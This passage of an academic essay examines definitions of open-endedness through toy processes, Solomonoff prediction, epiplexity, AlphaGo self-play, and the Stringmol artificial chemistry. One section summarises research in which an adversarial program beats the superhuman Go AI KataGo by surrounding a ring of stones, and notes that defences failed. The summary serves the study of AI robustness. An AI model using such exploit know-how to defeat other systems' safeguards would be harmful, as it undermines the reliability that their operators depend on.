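With t = 10, the observer's error is 101 for the twentieth number and 901 for the fortieth. With t = 15, his error for the twentieth number falls to 26. Novelty and learnability both hold forever, so the noise is open-ended for him.

He learns nothing from the numbers. His forecast for number 20 improves because he restarts his imaginary climb from zero each time, so the forecast shrinks towards the true value as number 20 gets closer. It would improve just as much if he saw only the time and none of the numbers. Any check of his record would show the problem, since at time 10 he predicted 10 for a number that almost certainly came out between −3 and 3. But the definition doesn't require such a check. It constrains only the observer's loss, and squared error satisfies that constraint.

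The example needs a model whose prediction may depend on T. The formula in the 2024 paper writes the model as X̂ₜ, without a T, although the text describes it as predicting an arbitrary future artifact. On a stricter reading, the observer would have to make one guess c for all later artifacts. Her error on the noise would then be 1 + c² at every distance, and novelty would fail, as it should. But the stricter reading causes a different problem, because it lets counting pass. An observer limited to one guess does worse the further ahead she looks, even if she understands counting perfectly. If she always guesses the next number, her guess for any given later number also improves as she sees more. The random walk passes on both readings, because the best prediction of it is the same at every distance.

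### Whether ideal observers would agree

A natural response is to exclude bad forecasters. Hughes and colleagues do something like this when they answer the objection that their definition is subjective. They argue that it is only as subjective as the notion of predictability it rests on, and that one may believe Solomonoff induction models predictability objectively. If reasonable observers are those whose predictions eventually approximate Solomonoff induction, they would eventually agree on which systems are open-ended.

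Solomonoff induction, which the mathematician Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is an idealised method of prediction. Neth (2022), in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*, explains how it works. One writes the observations as a string x of 0s and 1s and considers every program whose output starts with x, leaving out programs that merely add unused code to a shorter one. A program that is ℓ bits long gets the weight 2^(−ℓ), so each extra bit halves its weight. If λ(x) is the total weight of these programs, the probability that the next bit is 1 is

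λ(x1)/λ(x),

where x1 is the string x followed by a 1. After ten zeros, for instance, a program that prints zeros forever competes with one that prints ten zeros and then ones. If the first is ten bits shorter, it gets 1,024 times the weight.

*Universal Learning Theory* (2011) reports the main result in favour of this method, which is that its predictions converge to the true probabilities, even many steps ahead, whenever the observations come from a computable probability distribution. An observer using this method would soon stop predicting the imaginary climb, because a short program for plain noise predicts the numbers far better. The reply therefore succeeds against the bad forecaster.

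It doesn't work against the walk. An ideal observer would eventually learn that the coin is fair, but that doesn't tell her how it will land. Suppose her loss is logarithmic, so that it measures her surprise in bits. Five tosses ahead, the walk can be in six places, with probabilities of 1, 5, 10, 10, 5 and 1 out of 32, and her expected surprise is about 2.2 bits. It is about 2.7 bits at ten tosses and 3.5 bits at thirty, and from there each fourfold increase in distance adds about one bit. Her expected surprise grows without limit as she looks further ahead, and for the walk's position after any given toss, it falls as that toss gets nearer. The walk is therefore open-ended even for an observer who already knows its law completely.

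An equally ideal observer with the odd-or-even loss, however, finds the walk perfectly predictable. The two observers assign the same probabilities to everything and still disagree. Requiring an ideal predictor rules out bad models but doesn't determine the loss, which the theory of ideal prediction treats as a separate input. In *Universal Learning Theory* and *Convergence and Loss Bounds for Bayesian Sequence Prediction*, someone first specifies the loss for each decision under each outcome, and the predictor then makes the decision with the lowest expected loss.

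One could require everyone to use logarithmic loss on the whole artifact, fonts included, though the walk would then count as open-ended. Even this wouldn't produce agreement, because someone still has to decide what the artifacts are. Suppose a clerk records the tosses instead of the positions. Anyone can turn one record into the other by adding or subtracting, so they contain the same information. But each toss carries exactly one bit of surprise, however far ahead it lies and however many earlier tosses one has seen. Both conditions therefore fail, and the walk becomes an ordinary noisy television with two pictures. Whether the process is open-ended thus depends on how the clerk records it, even for the same ideal observer with the same kind of loss. Neth mentions in a footnote the related difficulty that Solomonoff predictions of real events depend on how one encodes those events as a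 string.

Neth's main argument concerns the word "approximating". The weights depend on the choice of a universal machine, which is roughly a choice of programming language. In some languages the shortest program for ten zeros followed by ones is shorter than the program for zeros alone, so an observer who uses such a language expects a one next. Defenders reply that observers who use different languages converge as the data accumulate. When faced with the objection that no computer can carry out Solomonoff induction, they reply that computable approximations exist. Neth argues that these replies conflict, because different computable approximations don't always converge. Hughes and colleagues therefore have a guarantee of agreement only for observers that nobody can build. They can still stipulate that only observers who end up close to the ideal count as reasonable, but then they need some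 other way to show that a particular person or program is one of them.

A smaller problem concerns "eventually". Novelty and learnability must hold at every time, including the start, so two observers who make identical predictions from the thousandth artifact onwards may still reach different verdicts because of what happened at the tenth. Ignoring an initial stretch would fix this with little downside.

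### Measuring structure

A more recent measure, Ω, is meant to exclude noise and trivial novelty directly. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025) propose it in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* for systems that move between distinct states. Ω is high when a system repeatedly settles into different long cycles, stays in each for a while and then leaves. They tested it on simulated networks of 100 on-off nodes, each running for a million steps. Ω goes to zero for a system that stays in a single cycle, for pure noise, and for novelty that never recurs. Counting scores zero because it never recurs, but so would a workshop that never built the same aircraft twice. Requiring recurrence makes more sense for the biological networks they have in mind, where a persistent cycle can represent a type of cell. They describe Ω as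 a diagnostic for one aspect of open-ended evolution, not a conclusive test on its own.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, offer a more general tool. They ask how much structure an observer with limited computing time can extract from data. Among all programs that run within the time limit, they look for the program P that minimises

length of P + expected number of bits needed to encode the data with P's help.

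Finzi and colleagues call the length of the best program the epiplexity of the data, which represents its structure. The remaining bits are the time-bounded entropy, the part that this observer can't distinguish from chance. Uniform noise has high entropy but almost no epiplexity, because a very short program describes it as well as any other. They prove nearly the same for the output of a good pseudorandom generator, a short program whose output no fast program can distinguish from real noise.

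Their argument about uniform noise also applies to the walk. The first n positions contain n random bits, one for each toss. A short program of c bits can state the rule of the walk, and the tosses take another n bits to encode, for a total of n + c. The random part can't be smaller than n, so the structure can't exceed c, however long the walk gets. The clerk's record of tosses gives the same result, except that the walk's program needs a few extra bits to add up the tosses. Counting has no random part and very little structure. All three toy systems therefore have almost no structure as measured by epiplexity.

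Epiplexity still depends on the observer, but on the observer's computing power rather than taste. Finzi and colleagues show this with cellular automata, rows of on-off cells in which a fixed rule sets each cell's next state from its current state and those of its two neighbours. They trained language models to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Under one rule the models quickly learned to predict perfectly, and under another they made no progress. Under a third the error kept falling slowly, and this data had by far the most epiplexity. All three rules are equally short, and an observer with unlimited time could run them.

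Finzi and colleagues developed epiplexity to help people choose training data, but one could also use it to define an open-ended system as one whose growing record contains ever more epiplexity. They prove, under a standard assumption from cryptography, that data with unboundedly growing epiplexity exist, so the definition could be met. It would reject counting, the random walk and noise without anyone having to say which features of an artifact matter.

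Besides the time limit, two choices would remain. One is how to present the data. Finzi and colleagues trained models on chess games in two formats. When the moves came before the final board, a model could work out the board by following the moves. When the board came first, the model had to infer how the game had reached it. This format was harder to predict, but with enough computing power the models extracted more structure from it. Converting tosses to positions changes little because it is easy in both directions, whereas recovering a whole chess game from its final board is hard.

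The other choice is whether to care about the structure at all. Finzi and colleagues make clear that epiplexity doesn't indicate whether the structure is relevant to any particular task. A workshop that kept building the same aircraft but painted each one according to an ever more intricate scheme could score as well as one that kept inventing new wings.

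## AlphaGo judged by an expert, an amateur and a perfect player

Counting, the random walk and noise have no goal, so they don't show how the 2024 definition applies to a system that clearly has one. DeepMind built AlphaGo to win at Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19×19 grid to surround territory. In 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best professionals, four games to one. Hughes and colleagues call AlphaGo their first archetypal open-ended system.

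### Self-play and its artifacts

AlphaGo first learned to imitate human experts from records of their games, then improved by self-play. In self-play, a program plays against a copy or an earlier version of itself, and training makes the moves that led to wins more likely. The stronger version then becomes the next opponent. AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 successor, used no human games and started with only the rules. It played 4.9 million games against itself in three days and then won all 100 games against the version that had defeated Lee.

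The artifacts here are the successive policies that training produces. A policy gives a move for every position, so a single game reveals only a small part of it. An observer who tries to predict the fiftieth policy after seeing the first ten is trying to predict how a much later version of the program will play.

### Three verdicts

An expert finds these policies both novel and learnable. Their moves surprise her, and she can improve by studying them, but a later version will still beat her. If she could predict every move of that later version, she could play those moves herself and match it, so her defeats suggest that it still surprises her. Mok Jin-seok, the director of South Korea's national Go team, described a similar experience. He said AlphaGo was at first so hard to understand that he almost felt he was playing an alien, but he got used to it with a great deal of experience.

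An average player can follow AlphaGo's early, weak policies. As the program improves, its moves depend on consequences too far ahead for her to work out, and eventually seeing more policies no longer helps her predict later ones. The later policies still surprise her, but the sequence is no longer learnable for her, so the system is open-ended to her for a short time at most.

The third observer is an oracle who knows perfect play. Go has no dice or hidden cards and only finitely many positions, so perfect play exists, although researchers have worked it out only for small boards, up to 7×7. The oracle finds nothing new in AlphaGo, but this result depends on the loss function, because knowing the best move doesn't tell her which mistake a half-trained program will make. Suppose she always predicts perfect play, and her loss is the number of points by which a policy falls short of it. If successive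 versions fall short by 20, 10, 5 and 2 points, her loss keeps shrinking, so no later policy is harder to predict and the novelty condition fails. If her loss also counted which mistakes the program made, or which of two equally good moves it chose, some policies could surprise her.

The oracle's existence also suggests that AlphaGo's novelty must run out. If a policy picks one definite move in each situation, the rules of Go allow only finitely many policies. Training could not keep producing new ones forever, so it could not meet the 2023 definition by Sigaud and colleagues, which requires infinitely many distinct things. The 2024 definition can still count AlphaGo as finitely open-ended, with a horizon that may lie far beyond any training run anyone will pay for.

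### A fixed objective that the definition ignores

AlphaGo's objective, winning at Go, is easy to identify. Generations of players settled the fixed rule that decides who has won, and DeepMind chose to reward winning. Winning is a selection rule that affects what the system produces, because training strengthens whatever wins. The objective also has an end state in principle, since a program that played perfectly would have nothing left to improve.

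None of this disqualifies AlphaGo under the 2024 definition, because neither of its conditions concerns what drives the system. A system with one fixed objective can therefore be open-ended, as long as pursuing that objective keeps producing policies that the observer finds surprising and can learn from. *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning* goes further by including lasting improvement in performance in its definition of open-endedness.

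A critic who says that AlphaGo pursues a fixed objective is right, but Hughes and colleagues can agree without revising their definition. This criticism doesn't depend on the four-step argument about the observer, because AlphaGo's objective is part of its training and would exist without an observer. The criticism does matter for definitions that require the absence of a fixed objective, such as the one in *Hyperagents*. Anyone who uses such a definition must either exclude AlphaGo or explain why winning doesn't count as a fixed objective.

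One such explanation comes from Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*. They call self-play open-ended because it sets and masters a series of objectives instead of optimising one specified in advance. They write φ(v, w) for how well player v does against player w, with positive values for a win. Each round of self-play takes the current player vₜ and looks for a new player that beats it:

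φ(vₜ₊₁, vₜ) > 0.

The opponent and the task change in every round, but the function φ, which decides who wins, stays the same, much like the distance rule in novelty search.

Whether the changing opponents really amount to a series of objectives depends on the game. In a game that Balduzzi and colleagues call transitive, every player has a rating f, and results depend only on the difference:

φ(v, w) = f(v) − f(w).

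The best player against any opponent is then the one with the highest rating. Changing the opponent doesn't change which player is best, so the series of objectives is a single objective. New opponents can still be useful in training. In a closely related kind of game, where ratings determine the chance of winning, a program learns almost nothing from an opponent it nearly always beats, and self-play gives it an opponent of about its own strength.

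Rock-paper-scissors has no such rating. A program that always switches to whatever beats its latest version goes from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock, without getting better overall. It has no final goal, but an observer soon learns the cycle and predicts every later choice, so the program fails the novelty condition. Constantly changing the immediate objective is therefore not enough to make a system open-ended. It isn't necessary either, since AlphaGo can be open-ended with a fixed objective.

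Go has features of both kinds of game. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues prove in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* (2020) that it contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, in which each strategy beats the one before it and the first beats the last. Their proof treats the early moves as messages. Using only half the board, each player can send at least 1,000 bits before the result is settled, which is enough to identify the strategy they are following. The players can then play out the result that a prearranged table assigns to that pair of strategies.

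Nobody trying to win would use these strategies, which Czarnecki and colleagues describe as very weak. They expect such cycles to matter much less as players get stronger, and their tests on nine games are consistent with this. If they are right, AlphaGo's later training mostly moved it up a single scale of strength, as a critic would describe it.

### What people have learned from the programs

The expert's verdict depends on people being able to learn from superhuman play. There is good evidence that they can, though it doesn't quite test the learnability condition.

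Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used a superhuman program to generate 58 billion alternative game patterns and compared the win rate after each actual move with the win rates after moves the program would have chosen. Human decisions improved after superhuman programs appeared. Players also made previously unseen moves more often, and such moves became more closely associated with good play.

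*How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) looks more closely at the years around 2017, when the superhuman program Leela became freely available. Its data cover 749,190 moves by 1,241 professionals in major games from 2015 to 2019. Before the release, a typical move gave up 2.47 percentage points of winning probability compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this gap shrank by about 0.76 points, or 30.5%. Professionals are not allowed to consult programs during a match, so they had learned something they could use on their own.

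Other changes in professional Go could also have raised the standard of play, but a natural experiment makes them less likely to be the whole explanation. *Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) reports a 2021 finding by Shin and co-workers that Go players in the Korean army, who had no access to the new programs, didn't improve significantly, while players with access did.

One of Choi and colleagues' results comes close to a test of prediction. After the release, players more often chose the move that the program rated best, and a player who finds that move unaided has in effect predicted what the program would do. But the program was finished, whereas the learnability condition concerns a series of policies, and nobody in these studies worked through AlphaGo's successive versions in order. The results show that strong play contains patterns people can learn, which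 makes the expert's verdict plausible but doesn't establish it.

Schut and colleagues (2025) tried to teach such patterns directly in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*. AlphaZero is a later DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by self-play. The researchers extracted chess concepts from its internal workings and kept those that were absent from human games and that another program could learn. Four grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions to some of them, and then tried new positions. All four improved, but the sample was very small, and the researchers had already discarded concepts that seemed hard to teach. This filtering affected what the grandmasters were taught but not how AlphaZero had learned to play.

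Results for elite chess are less encouraging. Bilalić and colleagues took 11.6 million decisions from games between 1985 and 2021 involving each year's top 20 players, top 20 juniors and top 20 seniors, and compared them with the choices of a leading chess program. The best players had improved steadily over the decades, but the arrival of programs like AlphaZero brought no clear further gain. Older programs were already several hundred points stronger than any human on the Elo scale, the standard rating system, and the new ones added fewer than 30 points to that lead.

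The former world champion Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said in 2019 that he had become "a very different player in terms of style". He sacrificed pieces more often for long-term advantages. His measured accuracy in 2018 and 2019 was among his best but below his early-2010s peak. How much he seems to have learned therefore depends on whether an observer looks at his style or only at his accuracy.

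There is less evidence about the average player. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) studied more than 50,000 chess players and 1.6 million tournament games from 1970 to 2000. It compared players in western Europe, where chess computers arrived from 1977, with players in the Soviet Union, where they arrived only after 1989. Access to the computers improved results only for players weaker than the computers of the time. Ordinary players can therefore learn from a stronger machine. But the early computers played at best like amateurs, so this doesn't show that an amateur could keep learning from something like AlphaGo.

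### Whose standard makes Go learnable?

Hughes and colleagues remark that people can learn from AlphaGo's games largely because people invented Go. This partly supports the critics who say that designers move the objective into the domain. Players created the game and kept playing it for thousands of years because they found it worth studying.

Czarnecki and colleagues suggest that such games must give players a sense of progress as they practice and allow many styles of play, each with its own strengths and weaknesses. Pure rock-paper-scissors offers no progress, and people rarely use it to measure strategic skill. If games survive for these reasons, human players had selected Go for something like learnability long before DeepMind trained a program on it.

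Suppose instead that DeepMind had trained the same program on a machine-designed game whose winning conditions a large neural network could learn but no person could understand. The objective would still be to win, and self-play would work the same way, but even an expert at human games might learn nothing from the program's policies. Since the objective is the same in both cases, it can't explain why people learn from AlphaGo, but people's choice of game can.

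So human taste influenced AlphaGo's output, but only through the rules. Nobody rated the policies for interest during training, and the expert's loss function didn't determine which moves the program learned. AlphaGo Zero is a clearer case because it was trained without human games. After watching a few of its matches, Mok and his team thought it played more like a human than its predecessors. This is only an impression, but it fits the idea that Go itself leads strong players, human or not, towards some of the same moves.

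AI has since influenced human players too. Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *The dual edges of AI*, studied opening patterns in nearly 70,000 professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. They defined a pattern as the first eight alternating moves in one corner. One pattern, almost never used before 2017, soon accounted for 18.7% of all patterns played. The combined share of the four most common patterns had been between 8% and 13% for many years, then rose to as much as 37%.

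The programs rate moves only by the probability of winning, and professionals now choose their openings largely by that measure. The change was largest among the top players. Choi and colleagues think this is because the programs don't explain their moves, so a player needs great skill to understand why a new pattern works. The human observers adopted the system's standard for their own games rather than imposing their taste on it, and their openings became less varied.

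### What self-play missed

A system can satisfy the definition for an expert and still miss large parts of its domain. Novelty requires the system to keep producing surprises, but not every kind of surprise, just as an endless list of odd numbers includes no even ones.

KataGo, an open-source Go program released in 2019, uses techniques from AlphaGo Zero. It can beat the best human players, and South Korea's national team trains with it. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained an opponent solely to beat KataGo. It won more than 97% of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

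The attacking program doesn't play Go well, and human amateurs can beat it. In its main attack, it lets KataGo build a large ring of stones and then slowly surrounds the ring. KataGo doesn't detect the danger until it is too late to save the stones. People can learn this attack and use it without a computer's help. As in rock-paper-scissors, the attacking program beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacking program.

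Balduzzi and colleagues had warned in 2019 that self-play relies on the assumption that a player who beats the latest version will also beat earlier versions and other players. Training rewards a program for winning the games it plays, mostly against versions of itself. If none of those versions tries to surround a ring of stones, training does little to teach the program the defence. "Winning" therefore does not fully describe the selection rule, because the choice of opponents also affects which policies training produces. DeepMind and KataGo's developers fixed what counts as a win but left most of the choice of opponents to the system.

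The attack was also new to many experts and easy to learn, so it was the kind of thing an open-ended system should eventually produce for them. Self-play hadn't produced it, and researchers found it by training a program with a different aim. An oracle would already have known about the weakness, and if her loss counted a policy's worst possible result, she wouldn't have called KataGo close to perfect.

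The weakness has been hard to repair. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences: training KataGo on handmade positions that illustrate the attack, training it repeatedly against new attackers, and replacing its neural network with one of a different design. Some stopped the known attacks, but newly trained attackers beat all three, mostly with variations on the same ring of stones.

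## A simulated chemistry that moved outside its observers' measures

In all the cases so far, someone could say before the system ran what the observer would score, such as a position, a number of points or the quality of a Go move. The second step of the four-step argument is that judging always needs a standard fixed in advance. Susan Stepney and Simon Hickinbotham, artificial-life researchers at the University of York, study a simulated chemistry called Stringmol that counts against this rule. Over long runs, it produced behaviour that their existing measures couldn't describe, so they had to write new ones.

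### Strings that copy one another

Stringmol's molecules are short programs, each one a string of instructions. When two neighbouring strings have stretches that match, they may bind, and the computer then runs the code on the bound pair. Hickinbotham, Stepney and Hogeweg (2021), in *Nothing in evolution makes sense except in the light of parasitism*, started each run with copies of a hand-written string of 65 instructions. This string copies its partner one instruction at a time and then cuts the new string loose. The reaction is

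R + C → R + C + C,

where R is the replicator and C is the string it has bound to, which at first is another replicator. Copying sometimes goes wrong and produces mutants. Every string also has a small chance of decaying at each step, so a type of string lasts only if others keep copying it. The strings live on a grid, one to a cell, and a new string needs an empty cell nearby.

Nobody gives the strings a task or a score. A string does well if other strings copy it, and this soon favours parasites, which get copied by replicators but can't copy them in return. Parasites need no copying code, so they can be very short and therefore quicker to copy. If they spread too far, too few replicators remain to do the copying and the whole population decays. In earlier versions, where any string could meet any other, this could happen at any time. The grid gives some protection because replicators can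 spread into empty space ahead of the parasites. Even so, 12 of the 20 runs died out, while the other eight were still going after two million steps.

### What the general measures missed

Hickinbotham and colleagues first measured quantities that exist in almost any system of this kind. In the eight surviving runs, the population generally grew, and so did the number of species, meaning distinct sequences. The strings got shorter at first in all but one run, but reactions hardly got faster, and in the second half of most runs the strings grew longer and the reactions slower. This counts against the obvious explanation for the growth, that strings had become shorter and quicker to copy. The strings were reproducing more successfully while taking more time to do it, and the researchers couldn't explain how from these measurements.

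The researchers found the answer by following the programs instruction by instruction, mainly in one run. By step 600,000, the most common replicators in that run overwrote themselves with their own code before copying their partners. This usually changed nothing in the code, but it added a delay that was the same however short the partner was. Suppose copying a replicator takes 60 steps and copying a parasite takes 20, so the parasite is three times as quick to copy. If the overwriting adds 60 steps to both, the times become 120 and 80, and the parasite is only one and a half times as quick. The overwriting, which the researchers call self-scan, also roughly doubled the mutation rate, because each instruction now had two chances of being miscopied.

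By step 680,000 a longer replicator had appeared that checked its partner before copying. Partway through the reaction, it passed control to its partner's code, and copying began only if the partner could pass control back. The existing short parasites couldn't do this, but new ones soon could, because they arose by mutation from the replicators and inherited the ability. By step 1,500,000 the main replicators made two further checks, and only 323 of 5,671 reactions were parasitic. With so few parasites, the defences became a net disadvantage, so simpler replicators took over and parasites returned.

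One of the strings at the end of this run, labelled BBB, is hard to classify. When it reacts with the dominant replicator, the reaction cuts off the front part of the replicator instead of copying BBB. That fragment can't copy itself but can copy BBB, so BBB helps make the string it exploits. Hypercycles, in which two strings copy each other but neither can copy itself, came to dominate some other runs.

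The researchers first labelled every string a replicator, a parasite or "other". Stepney and Hickinbotham (2021) explain in *What is a Parasite?* that these labels stopped working because the same string could be a parasite with one partner and a replicator with another. So they applied the labels to reactions instead, and later to networks of reactions. A pair of strings, R and P, is parasitic if R can copy P but P can't copy R. Watching a run can't show what P is unable to do, so they test the strings separately, with guaranteed binding, no mutation and plenty of room. They also stopped calling one partner "active" and the other "passive", because evolved programs could run code on both. They note that researchers can often write definitions like these only after seeing the behaviour.

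In a later study, Stepney and Hickinbotham applied several measures to eight long runs of the grid version of Stringmol. Channon, Bedau and colleagues (2024), in *Editorial Introduction to the 2024 Special Issue on Open-Ended Evolution*, report that the study relied first on general measures, mainly one designed to separate evolutionary change favoured by selection from neutral drift, and then on measures made specifically for some of Stringmol's innovations. Stepney and Hickinbotham concluded that an open-ended system eventually moves outside its observers' current model of it, and therefore outside any measure based on that model. They argue that researchers should concentrate on the mechanisms that produce open-endedness rather than try to quantify it.

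Other general measures have the same limit. De Pinho and Sinapayen (2026), in *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, used statistics that track evolutionary activity, but first had to decide which components to track, and chose the simulated agents' genes. Packard, Bedau and colleagues (2019), in *An Overview of Open-Ended Evolution*, explain that in general one can gather statistics only on kinds of things specified beforehand. Researchers often work around this by defining a huge space of possible entities and starting the system in a small corner of it, which works until the system has exhausted the space.

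### New compared with what?

The idea that an open-ended system moves outside its model goes back to *Defining and Simulating Open-Ended Novelty* (Banzhaf, Baumgaertner and colleagues, 2016), which Stepney co-wrote. The paper defines novelty relative to a model (the description someone uses to study a system) and a meta-model (the set of concepts available for building such descriptions). It compares the meta-model to the key of a map.

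Suppose a biologist's model of an island lists the species there and the size of the finches' beaks. If the beaks grow, only a value in her model changes, which Banzhaf and colleagues call variation. If a new species appears, she has to add it to the model, but she already has the concept of a species, so this is innovation. If single cells start to form multicellular bodies, and her concepts allowed for only one level of organisation, she needs a new concept, so this is emergence. A system is open-ended if it can keep producing innovation or emergence, not just variation.

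This definition easily excludes counting, because the paper lists a whole number changing from 4 to 5 as an example of variation. It excludes the random walk for the same reason. But whether a system qualifies still depends on the observer. As Banzhaf and colleagues point out, a new species doesn't take the system outside an observer's model if that model already includes the species.

The definition also helps explain how a program with fixed rules can produce something new. *Definitions and Shortcuts*, a short paper by Banzhaf, Stepney and two co-authors, uses the example of Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that live or die depending on their neighbours. The code contains only cells and rules, but people who study the game also talk about gliders, patterns that travel across the grid. The model used to write the program therefore stays the same while the model used to describe its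 behaviour grows. Banzhaf and his colleagues doubt that ordinary simulations can keep this up indefinitely, because their code can't directly use the new things observers find in them.

Stringmol partly avoids this problem because its molecules are code and can rewrite themselves. In *Innovation, Variation, and Emergence in an Automata Chemistry*, Stepney and Hickinbotham (2020) report that the system produced all three kinds of novelty. The molecules could exploit some of these, while others were apparent only to outside observers.

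Under Banzhaf and colleagues' definition, Stepney and Hickinbotham's conclusion is almost true by definition, since a system that keeps forcing its observers to change their model won't stay within any one version of it. The Stringmol runs add evidence that this can happen repeatedly in a real program and make a measure useless, but they can't show that it would continue forever. The conclusion also doesn't carry over to the 2024 definition, because the random walk is open-ended under that definition when error is squared, even though its observer never needs any concept beyond position.

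Banzhaf and colleagues compare each novelty with the current model, which observers update as they go, so emergence of a given kind can happen only once. If winged flight required a new concept when insects evolved it, the flight of bats is at most an innovation. Taylor (2018), in *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them*, proposes comparing every novelty with the initial model instead, so that later cases count the same as the first. He argues that each such step opens up new possibilities, whether or not something similar has happened before. He also counts the continuing discovery of useful variations as a form of open-endedness, because even a fixed space can be too large for evolution to exhaust within the lifetime of the universe.

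Taylor's initial model provides only a baseline, so fixing it in advance supports the second step of the argument less than it may seem to. To see that insects and bats achieved the same kind of novelty, an observer needs the concept of flight, which the initial model lacked. The verdict also depends on the baseline, since an observer who starts with a richer model will find less novelty in the same history.

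### Subjective, or objective for a given observer?

If novelty depends on the observer's model, there may be no fact about which systems are open-ended. Packard and colleagues report that Kenneth Stanley and Lisa Soros said explicitly, in a 2016 workshop paper on the role of subjectivity in evaluating open-endedness, that what counts as interesting is subjective.

The problem is hard to avoid by leaving interest out of the definition. In an overview, Packard and colleagues, including Stanley, describe a deliberately simple system, built by Arend Hintze, that keeps producing new entities which are all statistically much the same. Few people would call it open-ended in an important sense, but to exclude it someone has to say which differences matter. Packard and colleagues call "interesting" vague and subjective and say that a more precise and objective term would be better.

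Hughes and colleagues respond to Stanley and Soros and to Stepney and Hickinbotham together by arguing that a judgment of open-endedness becomes objective and measurable once someone fixes the observer. Ideal observers can still have different loss functions, so the further suggestion that they would agree doesn't help here.

The main reply is correct but answers only part of the objection. Whether a coat fits is a matter of fact once we know who will wear it. Stanley and Soros could accept this and still say that the choice of observer, and of what the observer cares about, is subjective.

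The reply works surprisingly well against Stepney and Hickinbotham. The observer in the 2024 definition is fixed, but its predictive model learns, so its list of concepts can change. It could discover hypercycles and use them to improve its predictions under the same loss function. Their objection is therefore strongest against measures with a built-in list of things to count.

But the observer still has to choose, at the start, a loss function that will work for the whole run. Suppose she scores her predictions of whether each string is a replicator, a parasite or something else. Once a string can be a parasite with one partner and a replicator with another, she has no single right answer to score them against. If she predicts only the size of the population, her loss function will always work, but it will miss most of what Hickinbotham and colleagues found interesting, such as whether the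 population contains passwords.

She could instead score her prediction of every instruction in every cell of the grid. Stringmol's instruction set never changes, so this loss function can't become obsolete, and she can use any concepts to make her predictions. But the loss also depends on which strings happened to decay and which instructions happened to mutate, details as incidental as the fonts in a scientific paper. A measure such as epiplexity could exclude much of this randomness, but it wouldn't identify which of the remaining structure is worth caring about.

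A loss function that covers everything will include whatever later turns out to matter, but it also counts a lot of trivia, while a more selective one may leave out something important. Hughes and colleagues' reply guarantees an objective answer to the question the observer asked at the start, but it doesn't remove this difficulty, because by the end she may wish she had asked a different question.

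### Judging after the fact

Stepney and Hickinbotham had no measure of self-scan or of passwords when the runs began, yet they could recognise both as new and then define them precisely. Their work is a good counterexample to the second step of the argument if "a standard fixed in advance" means a definite measure of what the system will produce.

A critic could say that the researchers had a standard all along, because they wanted to know how strings get themselves copied. This is plausible, and it resembles Hertzmann's point that Elvis Presley's band wanted to record a good song. But a standard this vague doesn't determine how to compare a hypercycle with a password. The researchers had to make it more precise, and did so after seeing what the strings had done.

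The critic might instead say that people form new concepts by some fixed method, even if they can't describe it. Packard and colleagues give an example in which the method is known. Bedau and co-workers ran a learning algorithm on a stream of patents and counted a new cluster of technology as interesting if it was statistically strong enough for the algorithm to detect. Nobody listed the clusters beforehand, but the researchers chose the algorithm and therefore what it could detect. Perhaps human scientists also have a fixed method that limits what they can detect, though a much more complicated one.

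That version of the second step may well be true, but in it only a way of noticing things is fixed. The patent algorithm didn't specify which technologies people should invent, and it had no effect on the inventors. Calling this an objective makes the argument's conclusion easy to accept, but it also removes most of the original accusation.

A critic would do better to look at the rules inside Stringmol. Its designers chose the instructions, the grid and the rates of mutation and decay, and under those rules a type of string that nothing copies disappears. This selection rule affects what the system keeps, regardless of what anyone measures, but it doesn't specify an outcome. Under the same rules and from the same kind of starting string, 12 populations died out and 8 survived, some with hypercycles and some without.

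Judging after the fact is also a problem for the 2024 definition. Both of its conditions compare one prediction error with another. If an observer scores her predictions of parasites during the first half of a run and of hypercycles during the second, she can't compare the errors, so she can't say whether the system has become harder to predict. She could apply her final measures to the whole record. That would make the errors comparable, but she would have chosen the loss function knowing what the system had produced, which Hughes and colleagues forbid. She might, even unintentionally, have picked the measures that make the run look most impressive.

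Researchers can limit this risk by having other people check a definition, such as the one for parasitic pairs, against the same strings, and by applying measures developed on one run to the others. Hickinbotham and colleagues found self-scan and checks on the partner's code in all eight surviving runs, which suggests that these weren't peculiar to the run they studied most closely. A stricter test would apply the finished measures to runs that nobody had examined. The standard would then again be fixed in advance, at least until the strings did something else it couldn't describe.

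A verdict reached in this way can cover only what has already happened. Banzhaf and colleagues accept this limit even for life on Earth, which they say one can call open-ended only up to now. The finite version of the 2024 definition could allow a similar claim, because it applies to a limited period. But Hughes and colleagues also hope their definition will help people prove that systems are open-ended and search for new ones. Both uses require a loss function that someone can write down before seeing the artifacts.

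## Language models as judges of what is interesting

Stepney and Hickinbotham had no deadline for judging what was new in Stringmol, because they judged it afterwards and nothing they wrote affected the strings. A system that chooses its own next task needs such judgments while it is still running, and some researchers now get them from a language model. They show the model a proposed task, ask whether it is interesting, and use the answer to determine what the system does next. This makes the observer part of the system, and its standard of what is interesting becomes a rule for selecting tasks.

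### Observers inside the system

Hughes and colleagues describe a proxy observer as a part of the system that guides it towards artifacts that the real observer, who is outside the system, will find novel and learnable. The film producer who commissioned the scripts he expected a critic to praise was acting as a proxy observer. He could only guess at the critic's taste, and a proxy observer's predictions can also be wrong.

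Earlier systems used simple measures to judge what was interesting, such as how far an agent had misjudged the reward it would get. Hughes and colleagues think foundation models can do better, because they have learned from human writing what people tend to find interesting.

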